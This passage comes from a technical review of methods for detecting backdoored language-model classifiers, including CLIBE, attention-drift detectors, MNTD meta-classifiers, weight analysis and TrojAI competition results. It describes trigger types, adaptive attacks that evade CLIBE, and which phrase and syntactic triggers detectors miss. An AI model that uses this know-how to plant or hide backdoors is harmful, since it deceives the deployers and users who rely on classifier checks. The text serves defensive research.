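On toxicity detection, the task closest to the forum's, CLIBE flagged 90% to 100% of the backdoored BERT classifiers and none of the clean ones. It flagged 82.5% to 90% of the backdoored RoBERTa classifiers and 10% of the clean ones. FreeEagle did better on RoBERTa classifiers with a syntactic trigger, flagging 92.5% of them and no clean ones. PICCOLO did particularly badly on toxicity because it kept finding natural triggers in clean classifiers.

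CLIBE is less reliable when the trigger works on only one source class. Among four-label news classifiers with such backdoors, it detected 96% of those with a style trigger, 75% with a perplexity trigger and 58% with a syntactic trigger. This limitation doesn't affect the forum, because its classifier has only one possible source label for each target label.

A scan of a two-label BERT classifier takes a little over six minutes on one graphics card, about as long as one with PICCOLO and nearly twice as long as one with DBS. The forum could reuse the published settings for BERT and RoBERTa. For another architecture, it would need a few clean models to choose the layer and the size of the weight change. Zeng and colleagues used eight clean news classifiers per architecture for this, and the same settings worked on the other tasks.

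CLIBE was also tested on backdoors meant to evade it. Some attacks kept the backdoor out of the layer that CLIBE alters or confined it to earlier layers, and CLIBE still caught at least 97% of these models. Another attack varied the model's confidence on triggered texts to spread out the margins. CLIBE caught over 90% of these models when the trigger was perplexity or style, but an average of just over 70% when it was syntactic. The attacker never ran CLIBE during training and penalized low entropy, which would be a harder test.

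### Scanning public models

Zeng and colleagues also used CLIBE to scan 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. Two had entropies around 1.9, just below the threshold, and made few mistakes when the researchers tried perplexity, style and syntactic triggers on them. The third, a BERT toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the texts with a perplexity trigger.

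The researchers suspect a perplexity backdoor and reported the model to Hugging Face. The 96% shows that the classifier has a serious weakness, but not that anyone planted it. A badly trained toxicity classifier might also misclassify an offensive comment after a language model adds several sentences to it.

CLIBE identifies a suspicious pair of labels but not the trigger. If it flagged the forum's classifier, the forum could do what the researchers did and rewrite known harmful posts in several styles and sentence structures, or use a language model to extend them. If one kind of rewrite consistently changed the label from "harmful" to "benign", the forum would have a good reason to reject the checkpoint. If none did, the alarm would remain unexplained, and the trigger might still be a style that nobody tried.

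### Helping PICCOLO with long phrases

The same approach can help when the trigger is a fixed phrase but inversion recovers too little of it. Zeng and colleagues put PICCOLO's best candidate words in front of each reference text, then searched for a weight change, this time in a feed-forward layer. They chose this kind of layer because it processes each token separately, so the change could strengthen the response to the candidate words.

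PICCOLO and CLIBE were tested together on 40 BERT film-review classifiers with one-word triggers and 40 with long phrases. PICCOLO alone caught 95% of the one-word backdoors, and adding CLIBE did not improve on that. On long phrases, adding CLIBE raised detection from 70% to 80%, and the false positive rate stayed at 2.5%. The gain is only four models, so its size is uncertain.

One of these triggers was "intense felt constitutions immensity". PICCOLO's best candidate was "invidiousness forsaken", which shares no words with the trigger and flipped only 62.5% of the texts. With those words in place, a small weight change still produced the concentrated margins typical of a backdoor.

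### Attention that fixes on the trigger

Other detectors examine a classifier's internal response to a suspected trigger. Each BERT layer has several attention heads. To update the numbers that represent a token, a head gives every token in the text a weight that determines how much it contributes. These weights add up to 1. A head focuses on a token if that token gets the largest weight for more than a set share of the text's tokens. In a ten-token post, for example, the full stop might get the largest weight for eight of the tokens.

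Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, found that inserting the trigger often moves this focus to the trigger, whatever the rest of the text is about. They call this attention drift. In one backdoored film-review classifier, a head that had focused on "brilliant" switched to the trigger word "entirely". In classifiers trained on full-length film reviews, drift was far more common when the model had a backdoor:

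| What the head focused on before | Backdoored models with drift | Clean models with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a strong sentiment | 79% | 10% |
| Punctuation and BERT's start and end markers | 86% | 1% |
| Other words | 81% | 18% |

Drift explains only part of how the backdoor works. The triggers originally worked on about 97% to 100% of texts. When Lyu and colleagues switched off all the drifting heads, accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, so most of these texts still got the wrong label.

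The detector AttenTD inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into clean texts and keeps the words that flip at least 90% of the labels. It also joins the five most effective words into candidate phrases. It then inserts each candidate word or phrase and flags the classifier if the classifier's attention shifts to that candidate. On four sets of reviews, AttenTD's ROC-AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for T-Miner.

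*Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the check by examining only texts that contain the candidate trigger, without comparing them to the originals. The ROC-AUC was 0.94 to 0.97 without reference models and 0.95 to 0.98 with them, so detection works nearly as well for a deployer who has none.

Both detectors need the model's weights, some clean texts and, most importantly, a candidate trigger that works. Lyu and colleagues took their word and phrase triggers from the same lexicon of neutral words as their candidates, which made the search much easier than a deployer's would be. That lexicon would not include a string like "cf". If the candidates do not include the trigger, nothing attracts the abnormal attention, and the detector may pass a backdoored model. Dynamic triggers cause the same problem, since a phrase like "when you" flips far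 too few texts to qualify. All the text triggers in both papers were fixed characters, words or phrases, so the results do not show whether either detector can find style or syntax triggers.

Attention is more useful as a second check on a candidate trigger found by another method. Lyu and colleagues found that many clean BERT classifiers also had candidates, especially generated phrases, that flipped nearly every label. If DBS recovered such a phrase from the forum's classifier, the forum could check whether attention concentrated on it. If it did, that would be some evidence that the trigger was planted rather than natural. However, an attacker might train the backdoor to avoid this pattern, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

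*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the attention findings in nearly the same words, so it is not an independent replication.

### Attribution and the SRI detectors

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily affect the label. Attribution measures how much each part of the input or network contributes to the output. To compute it for attention, Lyu and colleagues scale a head's weights up from zero to their full value and add up the resulting changes in the prediction. In backdoored models, attention between the trigger and the other tokens had by far the largest effect.

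The research institute SRI International led a TrojAI team that used both attention and attribution patterns. Reese and colleagues also describe the team's TABDet detector, which condenses the classifier's final scores on triggered inputs into a summary of fixed size. This lets one detector learn from sentence classifiers, question-answering models and models that label names in text. TABDet is designed for inserted triggers, so it too offers little help with triggers based on style or syntax. In TrojAI's January 2022 language round, the SRI team reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.92 for the Purdue team's trigger inversion.

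Attribution patterns may also depend on the kind of model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) tested a detector on image classifiers, after training it on the attribution patterns of reference models. Its ROC-AUC was 0.95 on a simple handwritten-digit dataset but only 0.72 on TrojAI's third round, where the architectures and triggers varied much more. A deployer whose reference models differ from the downloaded classifier will probably see a similar drop.

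## Training a classifier to recognize backdoored models: meta-classifiers and weight analysis

Trigger inversion and CLIBE both assume something about how a backdoor works, such as that a short string flips the predicted label of almost every text. A meta-classifier instead learns to recognize backdoored models from examples. The defender collects or trains many models, some clean and some backdoored, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier, the meta-classifier, to separate the two groups by their vectors, and applies it to the suspect model.

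A meta-classifier can use numbers taken from the suspect model's outputs on chosen inputs or directly from its weights. In both cases, the suspect model has to resemble the models the meta-classifier was trained on. The forum has only one moderation classifier, so it would have to find or make a collection of models that are similar enough.

### MNTD: comparing outputs on tuned inputs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained the examples themselves. They call these shadow models, meaning models that the defender trains for the same task as the suspect, using a small dataset of the defender's own. Their method, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), has four steps:

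1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models that differ only in their random starting weights.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored shadow models. For each one, choose the trigger, the target label and the share of altered training examples at random.
3. Give every shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries, and join its outputs into one feature vector. For a classifier with two labels, like the forum's, the vector has 20 numbers.
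4. Train a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to predict from this vector whether the model has a backdoor.

To check a suspect model, the defender runs the ten queries through it and feeds the resulting vector to the meta-classifier, which returns a score. Step 2 uses a random mix of backdoors because the defender doesn't know what the attacker did. In the text experiments, each trigger was one or two random words from the vocabulary, placed anywhere in the text, and the attacker altered between 5% and 50% of the training examples.

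Random queries reveal little, because a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. MNTD therefore tunes the queries x₁ to x₁₀ together with the meta-classifier's weights θ, to minimize

Σ L(META(fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x₁₀); θ), bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is a shadow model, bᵢ indicates whether it has a backdoor, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The gradient passes back through the meta-classifier and the shadow models to the queries, so training gradually turns them into inputs on which clean and backdoored models differ. Without query tuning, the ROC-AUC dropped by as much as 30%.

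Words can't be adjusted gradually, so for text MNTD tunes a sequence of embeddings and feeds it directly into the model, bypassing the embedding matrix. The queries don't have to be real text, so MNTD doesn't need to convert the embeddings back into words, as trigger inversion does. However, because the queries bypass the embedding matrix, MNTD can't detect a backdoor that changes only the embedding of one rare word. The rest of the network is identical to a clean one, so every query gives the same output as it would without the backdoor.

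### How MNTD did on text

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on 256 clean and 256 backdoored film-review classifiers, and its ROC-AUC was 0.89. Two methods that search the training data for poisoned examples scored 0.88 and 0.96 on the same task, but a deployer without that data can't use them. Xu and colleagues also designed a variant of MNTD to resist attackers who know the detector. It leaves the meta-classifier's weights random and tunes only the queries, and it scored 0.97.

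The shadow models don't have to be good classifiers. The defender in this experiment had only 2% of the original training set, or about 190 sentences, so a deployer with 200 clean texts is in roughly the same position. The defender's clean shadow models were 72.6% accurate, compared with 74.7% for clean models trained on the attacker's larger dataset.

The result is weaker evidence that the method would work on a BERT classifier. These film-review models were small convolutional networks on top of fixed word embeddings, and a large pretrained model has far more ways to store a backdoor. The triggers in the test and shadow models were also generated by the same procedure, although no exact setting appeared in both. Xu and colleagues tested unfamiliar kinds of backdoor, but not on text. To test unfamiliar architectures, they trained the meta-classifier on five types of image network and tested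 it on a sixth, with a ROC-AUC between 0.81 and 0.90.

Later tests on images were much less favourable. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 58% for MNTD on five image datasets, where guessing would give about 50%. A badly placed threshold, which lowers accuracy but not ROC-AUC, may explain part of the difference. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that MNTD sets its threshold at the median score of the shadow models in its training set. If the way a suspect model was trained shifts all its outputs, its score may fall on the wrong side of that median whether or not it has a backdoor.

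MNTD also has a one-class version, which trains only on clean shadow models and flags any model that differs too much from them, so the defender doesn't have to anticipate any attacks. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 or higher on electricity-consumption data, but was no better than chance on film reviews. Xu and colleagues could not explain why it worked on some tasks and failed on others.

Training the shadow models takes most of the computation. For small networks that recognize handwritten digits, training took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and checking a suspect model then took less than three milliseconds. If fine-tuning BERT takes ten minutes, 4,096 shadow models would take 28 days. Xu and colleagues also got good results on images with 256 shadow models, which would take about 43 hours at that speed. A platform that hosts thousands of similar classifiers could train the shadow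 models once and check all of them, but the forum would need the same training to check one file.

### Features taken from the weights

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights. Weight analysis examines the weights for traces that many backdoored models share, without running the model.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI have larger weights than clean ones, as they might because they must react strongly to a small trigger. They computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of each weight tensor, which is a block of weights such as a matrix in one layer. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped too much to tell the two apart. But a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified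 64% of the models correctly when given the norm of every tensor separately. The norms therefore contain some information about the backdoor, though nobody has a good explanation of what it is.

The detector in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses more statistics. Its feature vector contains the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights, and a random forest learns from the vectors of 100 models, half of them backdoored. On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's 2022 mixed language round, this detector flagged 69% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. PICCOLO flagged 81% of the backdoored models but also 4% of the clean ones. The weight statistics depend on how the attacker trained the model, so an unusually long or aggressive training run can hide the backdoor from this detector.

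A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) added measures of each matrix's structure, using singular value decomposition. This method breaks a matrix into independent directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs along that direction. A backdoor might add an unusually strong response in one direction, which a simple average of the weights would hide. Reese and colleagues report that the team's detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on the 2023 question-answering round and checked the whole set of models in less than 50 minutes.

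The SRI team summarized each layer with 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues. It treated the layers as an unordered set so that the same detector could handle networks of different depths. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.77 on the 2022 mixed language round. This approach often fell short of the best detectors. Reese and colleagues suggest this may be because histograms discard too much information and because the order of the layers matters.

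The SRI team also tried to learn features from the raw weights instead of choosing them by hand. On a round of small malware classifiers, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. But analysing ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 GB of memory on the team's graphics card. BERT has dozens of matrices about that size or larger.

### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues asked whether a very simple classifier could separate clean from backdoored models using individual weights as features. Their method assumes that all the models share an architecture, so that weight number 5,000 is in the same place in each of them. It has five steps:

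1. Subtract the weights of a reference model from each model. Here this means the public base model that all of them were fine-tuned from, such as the original BERT.
2. Divide the remaining numbers in each tensor by their standard deviation.
3. Train a separate classifier on each tensor, test it on models left out of its training, and keep the 25 tensors that work best.
4. Rank the individual weights in these tensors by how well each one separates the two groups on its own, and keep the best 1,000.
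5. Fit a logistic regression to the selected weights.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A sum of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the model has a backdoor.

The first two steps work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one weight is 0.500 in the public BERT, 0.501 after clean fine-tuning and 0.503 after fine-tuning with a backdoor. The two fine-tuned weights differ by less than half a percent, but subtracting the public weight leaves changes of 0.001 and 0.003. If another publisher used a higher learning rate (larger training steps) that doubled every change, the clean model's change would be 0.002 instead of 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling. Huster and colleagues point out that subtraction alone doesn't affect whether a straight boundary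 can separate clean models from backdoored ones, because it shifts every model by the same amount.

Step 4 measures how far each weight's ROC-AUC is from 0.5, because a weight that is usually smaller in backdoored models (a ROC-AUC of 0.1, for example) is as useful as one that is usually larger (0.9).

With so many weights, some will look useful by chance. If the defender had 20 clean and 20 backdoored BERT models and no weight contained any information about whether a model is backdoored, about 100,000 of the 110 million weights would still have a ROC-AUC of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. Step 3 reduces this risk by testing each tensor on models not used in the fit. It also keeps BERT's embedding matrix, with its 23 million weights, from crowding out a much smaller tensor that might be more informative.

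The method did very well on the 2023 question-answering round. It had 120 training models from three architectures, or about 40 for each. Removing or changing one part at a time gave these results:

| Version | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.97 |
| Without subtracting the reference model | 0.90 |
| Without selecting tensors | 0.91 |
| With the weights in each tensor sorted by size | 0.81 |

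The best competing detector scored 0.99, but its designers had probably tuned it to that round, as was usual in the competition. Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round.

The selection step is weak when the attacker changes only one word's embedding. It selects weights that differ consistently across many backdoored models, but each trigger word has its own row of weights in the embedding matrix, so it would select the changed weights only if many of the training models used the same trigger word.

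### Hidden units in a different order

Sorting lowered the score on question answering but is essential for another kind of model. A layer's hidden units have no natural order. For example, a layer might have two inputs and two hidden units, one with incoming weights of 0.2 and −0.7 and the other with 0.9 and 0.4. If the units swap places and their outgoing weights move with them, the network computes the same outputs, but the layer's first weight is now 0.9 instead of 0.2.

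Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with their units in different orders, even if they learn the same task. Weight number 5,000 may help to detect insults in one model and punctuation in another, so comparing its value across models is pointless. Sorting each tensor's weights from smallest to largest solves this. For example, the lists (0.4, −0.7, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.4, −0.7) both become (−0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9). Position 5,000 then always holds the tensor's 5,000th-smallest weight, which can be compared across models. However, sorting removes the information about which connection each weight belongs to.

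Singular values don't depend on the order either. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values of 3 and 1, and swapping the rows doesn't change them. Simple statistics such as the mean and maximum have the same advantage, so detectors that use them don't need to sort anything.

Huster and colleagues used image classifiers to compare the linear method with and without sorting. The models trained from random weights came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, and the fine-tuned models came from TrojAI.

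| Image classifier | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| From random weights, 10 types of object | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| From random weights, 100 types of object | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From random weights, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

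The reversal occurs because models fine-tuned from the same base start with their hidden units in the same order, and small training steps rarely give a unit a completely new role. Their weights are already aligned, so sorting them only discards useful information.

### Why the method needs a familiar base and recipe

Most downloadable text classifiers began as a public model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which suits the linear method. The deployer can download the same base model and subtract its weights from the classifier's, leaving only the changes made to the base. If the reference models share that base and a similar training recipe, most of the remaining differences between clean and backdoored models should come from the backdoor.

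Subtracting the base model's weights stops working when the checkpoint has an unfamiliar base. The publisher of the forum's classifier might have started with a version of BERT already trained further on millions of social media posts. After subtracting the original BERT, the forum would be left mostly with the effects of that extra training, which could easily be larger than those of a backdoor. If the architecture is also different, the weights don't correspond at all. And if the publisher trained the model from random weights, the units will be in a different order.

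Meta-classifiers can do just as badly on models trained in unfamiliar ways. The linear method scored 0.96 on TrojAI's first object-detection round but 0.52, barely better than chance, on a later one. Reese and colleagues note that the first round used two architectures and a single dataset, which favoured meta-classifiers, while the later round used a variety of both. The later round's test models also had different triggers from its training models. The linear method's cross-entropy there was 1.14, far worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by always outputting 0.5, so it was often confidently wrong. A deployer would see a high or low probability and no sign that the suspect model was unlike those used to train the detector. On the same round, the ICSI team's weight statistics scored 0.75 and a trigger-inversion method scored 0.93.

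A new trigger doesn't always cause this failure. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on models with one trigger, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on models with the other. With sorting, the ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. These models shared a dataset and a training recipe, so only the trigger changed, whereas a downloaded checkpoint may differ in several ways at once.

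Model size also matters. Huster and colleagues found that backdoors in question-answering models were easier to detect in the smaller architectures, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, than in RoBERTa. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network doing a simple task has many weights it doesn't need, and a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to notice. They warn that differences between architectures could have other causes, such as the larger number of features in a bigger model. Still, a BERT model that only has to separate harmful from benign posts probably has plenty of spare capacity.

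### Making reference models

The linear method generally needs about 50 training models, though some architectures need fewer. For the 2022 mixed language round, TrojAI supplied 210 training models for nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each, and many of the detectors were poor. When Huster and colleagues added the models from the public test set, which was three times as large as the training set, every detector reached at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77. The SRI team's histogram score was also 0.77, but that team did not have the extra models.

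The forum could make its own reference models if it knows which base model the publisher used. It could fine-tune 25 clean and 25 backdoored moderation classifiers from that base, using public datasets of abusive comments. At ten minutes per classifier, the training would take a little over eight hours. The forum should vary the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the dataset, so that the detector doesn't flag ordinary differences in training as backdoors. It should also vary the triggers, including writing styles and sentence structures, because the detector can only learn from the backdoors in its training set.

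Before using the detector, the forum can test it on held-out models made from a different dataset and with a different kind of trigger. If it can't separate the clean models from the backdoored ones, it probably won't work on a stranger's checkpoint either. Passing the test is only moderately reassuring, because the forum would have made both the training and test models and may not have thought of what the attacker did.

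Even reliable weight analysis gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't identify a trigger that the forum could insert into known threats to confirm the backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then trigger inversion to look for evidence. This suits a platform that has to check many models, but the forum has only one and can run trigger inversion in a few minutes, so a first screen would save very little time.

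### Detection with few reference models or none

Some weight checks compare parts of a suspect model with each other, so they can work without reference models. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) examines the final layer, which has one row of weights for each label. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoored model has to give the target label to triggered inputs of every kind, so the row for that label tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up the weights in each row and checks whether one total is an outlier.

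The detector checks for an outlier among the row totals with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose a classifier with ten labels has nine row totals ranging from −1.0 to 1.2 and one of 4.0. The gap is 2.8 and the range is 5.0, so Q is 0.56. For ten values, a Q above about 0.47 indicates an outlier at the usual 5% significance level, so the detector would flag the model.

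In an evaluation of more than 700 models, the method reportedly detected every backdoor on several standard datasets, but its published examples are images. The forum can't use it, because with only two labels the gap and the range are always the same and Q is always 1. The reasoning also holds only if the numbers entering the final layer are zero or positive. BERT's standard classifier allows negative numbers there, so the signature may be absent even with many labels. Natural variation also differs between architectures and datasets, and Reese and colleagues note that a large set of known models helps in setting a good threshold.

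Another way to get a comparison is distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Reese and colleagues call a detector based on distillation one of TrojAI's most successful methods for situations with little data. The detector makes several students from the suspect model and applies a statistical test to L1 norms, which are sums of absolute values. When the suspect model has a backdoor, the test reveals discrepancies between it and its students. Reese and colleagues give no accuracy figures in this description and don't say which kinds of model the method worked on.

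The approach is plausible for text. If the forum trained students on the classifier's outputs for ordinary posts, they would learn its normal behaviour but see no triggered posts to learn the backdoor from. They would also match the classifier's task and architecture, which is hard to do with models from elsewhere. But the students would be trained on different posts from the ones the publisher used, and probably far fewer, which could create discrepancies even if the classifier is clean. To measure these discrepancies, the forum could distil a few classifiers it had trained itself and knew were clean, though it would then need reference models again.

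## What the TrojAI language rounds measured

Developers usually test a detector on models they trained or downloaded themselves, so they know which ones have backdoors and can adjust the detector's settings to match. In the TrojAI competition, NIST prevented this by training the models, hiding most of them, and running each team's detector on the hidden ones. This test is closer than a developer's own to the forum's problem of judging a stranger's checkpoint, though only some of the hidden models were text classifiers.

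### Sealed programs and hidden models

For each language round, NIST trained hundreds of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. It gave teams one group, the training models, labelled clean or backdoored, to develop their detectors. It kept a second group, the test models, on its own server and scored the detectors on them. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they could change one setting at a time and keep whatever raised their test score. In most rounds, NIST therefore held back a third group, the holdout models, on which a detector tuned this way would do worse.

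Each team submitted its detector as a single file containing all the software it needed, and NIST ran the file on a machine without internet access. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST did not send the hidden models to the teams because people might have examined them by hand, and the aim was to test automatic detection. The forum can try out a recovered phrase by hand, so a careful deployer may do slightly better than the same detector did in the competition.

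Other parts of the design made the teams' task easier than the forum's. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, the documentation for the first language round, lists 20 clean example texts for each model, all taken from that model's own training data, while the forum's clean texts come from somewhere else. NIST also accepted only models that were at least 80% accurate, and it required the trigger in backdoored models to work at least 95% of the time.

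Reese and colleagues count another 15,464 sentiment models left over from this round, either surplus or not accurate enough. Nobody has screened the classifier downloaded from the forum for accuracy, so if it is clean but mediocre, it might cause a false alarm that the competition's models would not.

### Six rounds, three tasks

TrojAI (2021), in *Round5 is Now Live*, announced the move from image classifiers to sentiment classification on 24 February 2021. Five more language rounds followed. Reese and colleagues give these numbers of models:

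| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| May 2021 | Named entities | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| January 2022 | Mixed | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | – |

Other NIST records differ slightly. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021) lists a second release of 96 training models for April 2021, and *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) counts 410 holdout models for January 2022 instead of 420. Although the January round has "summary" in its official name, its models performed one of the three tasks from the earlier rounds rather than summarizing text.

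Only the two sentiment rounds and part of the January round concern text classification. Named-entity models label individual words as names of people, places and so on, while question-answering models pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. Their backdoors also behave differently. One question-answering model from August 2023 answered "playfully" whenever that word, its trigger, appeared anywhere in the passage. Good results on such models suggest that a detection method is sound, but they don't give an error rate for a moderation classifier.

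The sentiment models also differ from most classifiers that people download. For the March round, NIST took a public language model (BERT, GPT-2 or DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT) and left its weights unchanged. This model turned each review into a single vector, and NIST trained a small network to classify the vector as positive or negative. Any backdoor therefore had to be in the small network. The publisher of the forum's classifier probably fine-tuned all of BERT, so its backdoor could be in any layer, or in the embedding of one rare word.

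NIST describes the April models as similarly trained, and their small files, about 19 MB on average, fit that description. The January models average about 250 MB, which suggests that they include the language model itself. The sentiment classifiers in the January round are probably the closest match to the forum's, but they are only some of that round's 420 test models.

### How NIST varied the backdoors

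Within these limits, NIST varied the backdoors. Triggers in the March round were single characters such as "^", words such as "cromulent" or phrases such as "I watched an 8D movie". Reese and colleagues add that the phrases in TrojAI's text rounds ranged from meaningless combinations of words to common idioms. A model could have one trigger or two independent ones. Some triggers worked only in the first half of a text and others only in the second. NIST altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples in the class under attack. It also trained some classifiers on slightly disturbed vectors, in case this made backdoors easier or harder to find.

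NIST inserted each trigger into reviews and ran them through 100 clean classifiers to check that the trigger did not itself make a review more positive or negative. A neutral trigger is easier to distinguish from an ordinary word with a strong effect, but an attacker has no reason to choose one. If the trigger for the forum's classifier were a friendly phrase, it would push posts towards "benign" even in a clean model, and the detector might dismiss it after comparing the two models.

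### The flaw in the first round

The March 2021 round has by far the most training models, but its results are the least reliable. Reese and colleagues left it out of their analysis of detector errors because teams solved it immediately and because some of the supposedly clean models had backdoors. NIST's documentation attributes these backdoors to contamination during the packaging of the dataset. It lists 158 affected training models, 47 test models and 38 holdout models, and recommends using only the April data.

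If half of the 504 test models were meant to be clean, the 47 contaminated ones are about 19% of that half. Correctly flagging one of them would look like a false alarm. If NIST had scored the round with these labels, even a detector that gave every model with a trigger the same high score and all the rest a low one would have reached a ROC-AUC of only about 0.91.

The two teams with published inversion scores did better than that, with 0.94 and 0.95. Either the scores come from intact copies of the models or the detectors were reacting to something other than the triggers. The first explanation seems more likely, since a packaging error could affect the files for download without affecting those on the test server. Either way, training or calibrating a detector on the downloaded March models without removing the listed ones will teach it that some backdoored models are clean.

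The April round repeated the test with similar classifiers and far fewer training models. Its results are the competition's best evidence on detectors for text classifiers alone.

### Scores by team

Reese and colleagues report trigger-inversion results for the first five language rounds:

| Round | Purdue, ROC-AUC | Purdue, cross-entropy | Indiana University, ROC-AUC | Indiana University, cross-entropy |
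|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

In its earlier rounds, TrojAI set a cross-entropy target of 0.345, half the score of a detector that always outputs 0.5. Purdue's detectors scored below this target in all five rounds, while Indiana University's did so only in the first. The Purdue team reports that PICCOLO put the team in first place in April and May.

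Purdue's scores stayed steady even though the task changed twice and the number of training models fell from 1,656 to 48 between the first two rounds. The smaller number of models may explain why Indiana University's ROC-AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.79 on nearly the same kind of classifier. A method that learns its decision rule from labelled models does worse when there are few of them, whereas PICCOLO mainly needs them to set a threshold. But the published scores don't isolate the cause, and the flaw in the March data makes any comparison with that round uncertain.

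Indiana University's April detector was also badly calibrated. Its cross-entropy was 0.79, which is worse than it would have scored by always answering 0.5. The linear weight method also scored worse than that baseline on the later object-detection round. Someone with many models could still use the detector's ranking to decide which to examine first, but the forum has one model and would get only a misleading probability.

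Reese and colleagues list no inversion score for August 2023, the round in which weight analysis did well, but a Purdue entry had a ROC-AUC of 0.987.

### Which backdoors the detectors missed

Reese and colleagues compared the detectors' results with NIST's records of how it had built each model. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict which models the detector would classify correctly, then measured which model properties contributed most to the tree's predictions. They also calculated the detectors' accuracy on models with and without each property.

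The averages include only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, or 0.80 for September 2021. Each detector also had to have evaluated more than half of the models. The averages therefore describe the better entries, and a detector that the forum picked without checking its record could do much worse.

| Round | Group of models | Verdicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
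| April 2021 | Clean | 1,297 | 92% |
| April 2021 | Backdoored | 1,201 | 85% |
| May 2021 | Trigger type "word1" | 768 | 47% |
| May 2021 | Character trigger | 767 | 78% |
| September 2021 | Word trigger | 975 | 91% |
| September 2021 | Phrase trigger | 969 | 77% |
| January 2022 | Trigger type "NERPhrase" | 414 | 32% |
| January 2022 | Trigger type "ScPhrase" | 598 | 66% |

A verdict is one detector's judgement of one model, so 16 detectors judging 48 models produce 768 verdicts. The April figures are the most useful to the forum. On sentiment classifiers, the better detectors missed about 15% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean models.

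The September and January results both suggest that phrases are harder to detect than single words. Judging by their names, "NERPhrase" means a phrase trigger in a named-entity model and "ScPhrase" means one in a sentiment classifier. If so, the detectors missed a third of the sentiment classifiers with phrase triggers. The published counts imply that the detectors caught about 90% of the other backdoored models in the January round, excluding both phrase types. Most of the difficulty therefore came from a few kinds of backdoor, which a good average score would not have shown.

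The 47% average in May looks like an exception because "word1" appears to be a type of single-word trigger, but it probably reflects a weakness in one team's approach. Of the 16 detectors in that average, 14 came from PL-GIFT and only two from Purdue. When Liu and colleagues tested Purdue's PICCOLO on models from the same round, it detected 94% of the backdoors with word triggers. In September, when phrases were harder than words, eight of the 11 detectors came from Purdue, and PICCOLO is known to have more trouble with long triggers.

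Reese and colleagues' margins of error are also too narrow. Their margin for the 32% figure is 4.5 percentage points, which is correct only if all 414 verdicts are independent. The verdicts came from 25 detectors judging about 17 models, and similar detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If every detector had agreed on every model, the margin would be about 22 points. Phrase triggers in named-entity models were clearly hard to detect, but the true rate could be well above or below a third.

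### The effect of training and accuracy

In April, the detectors were less reliable on classifiers that had trained longer or reached higher accuracy:

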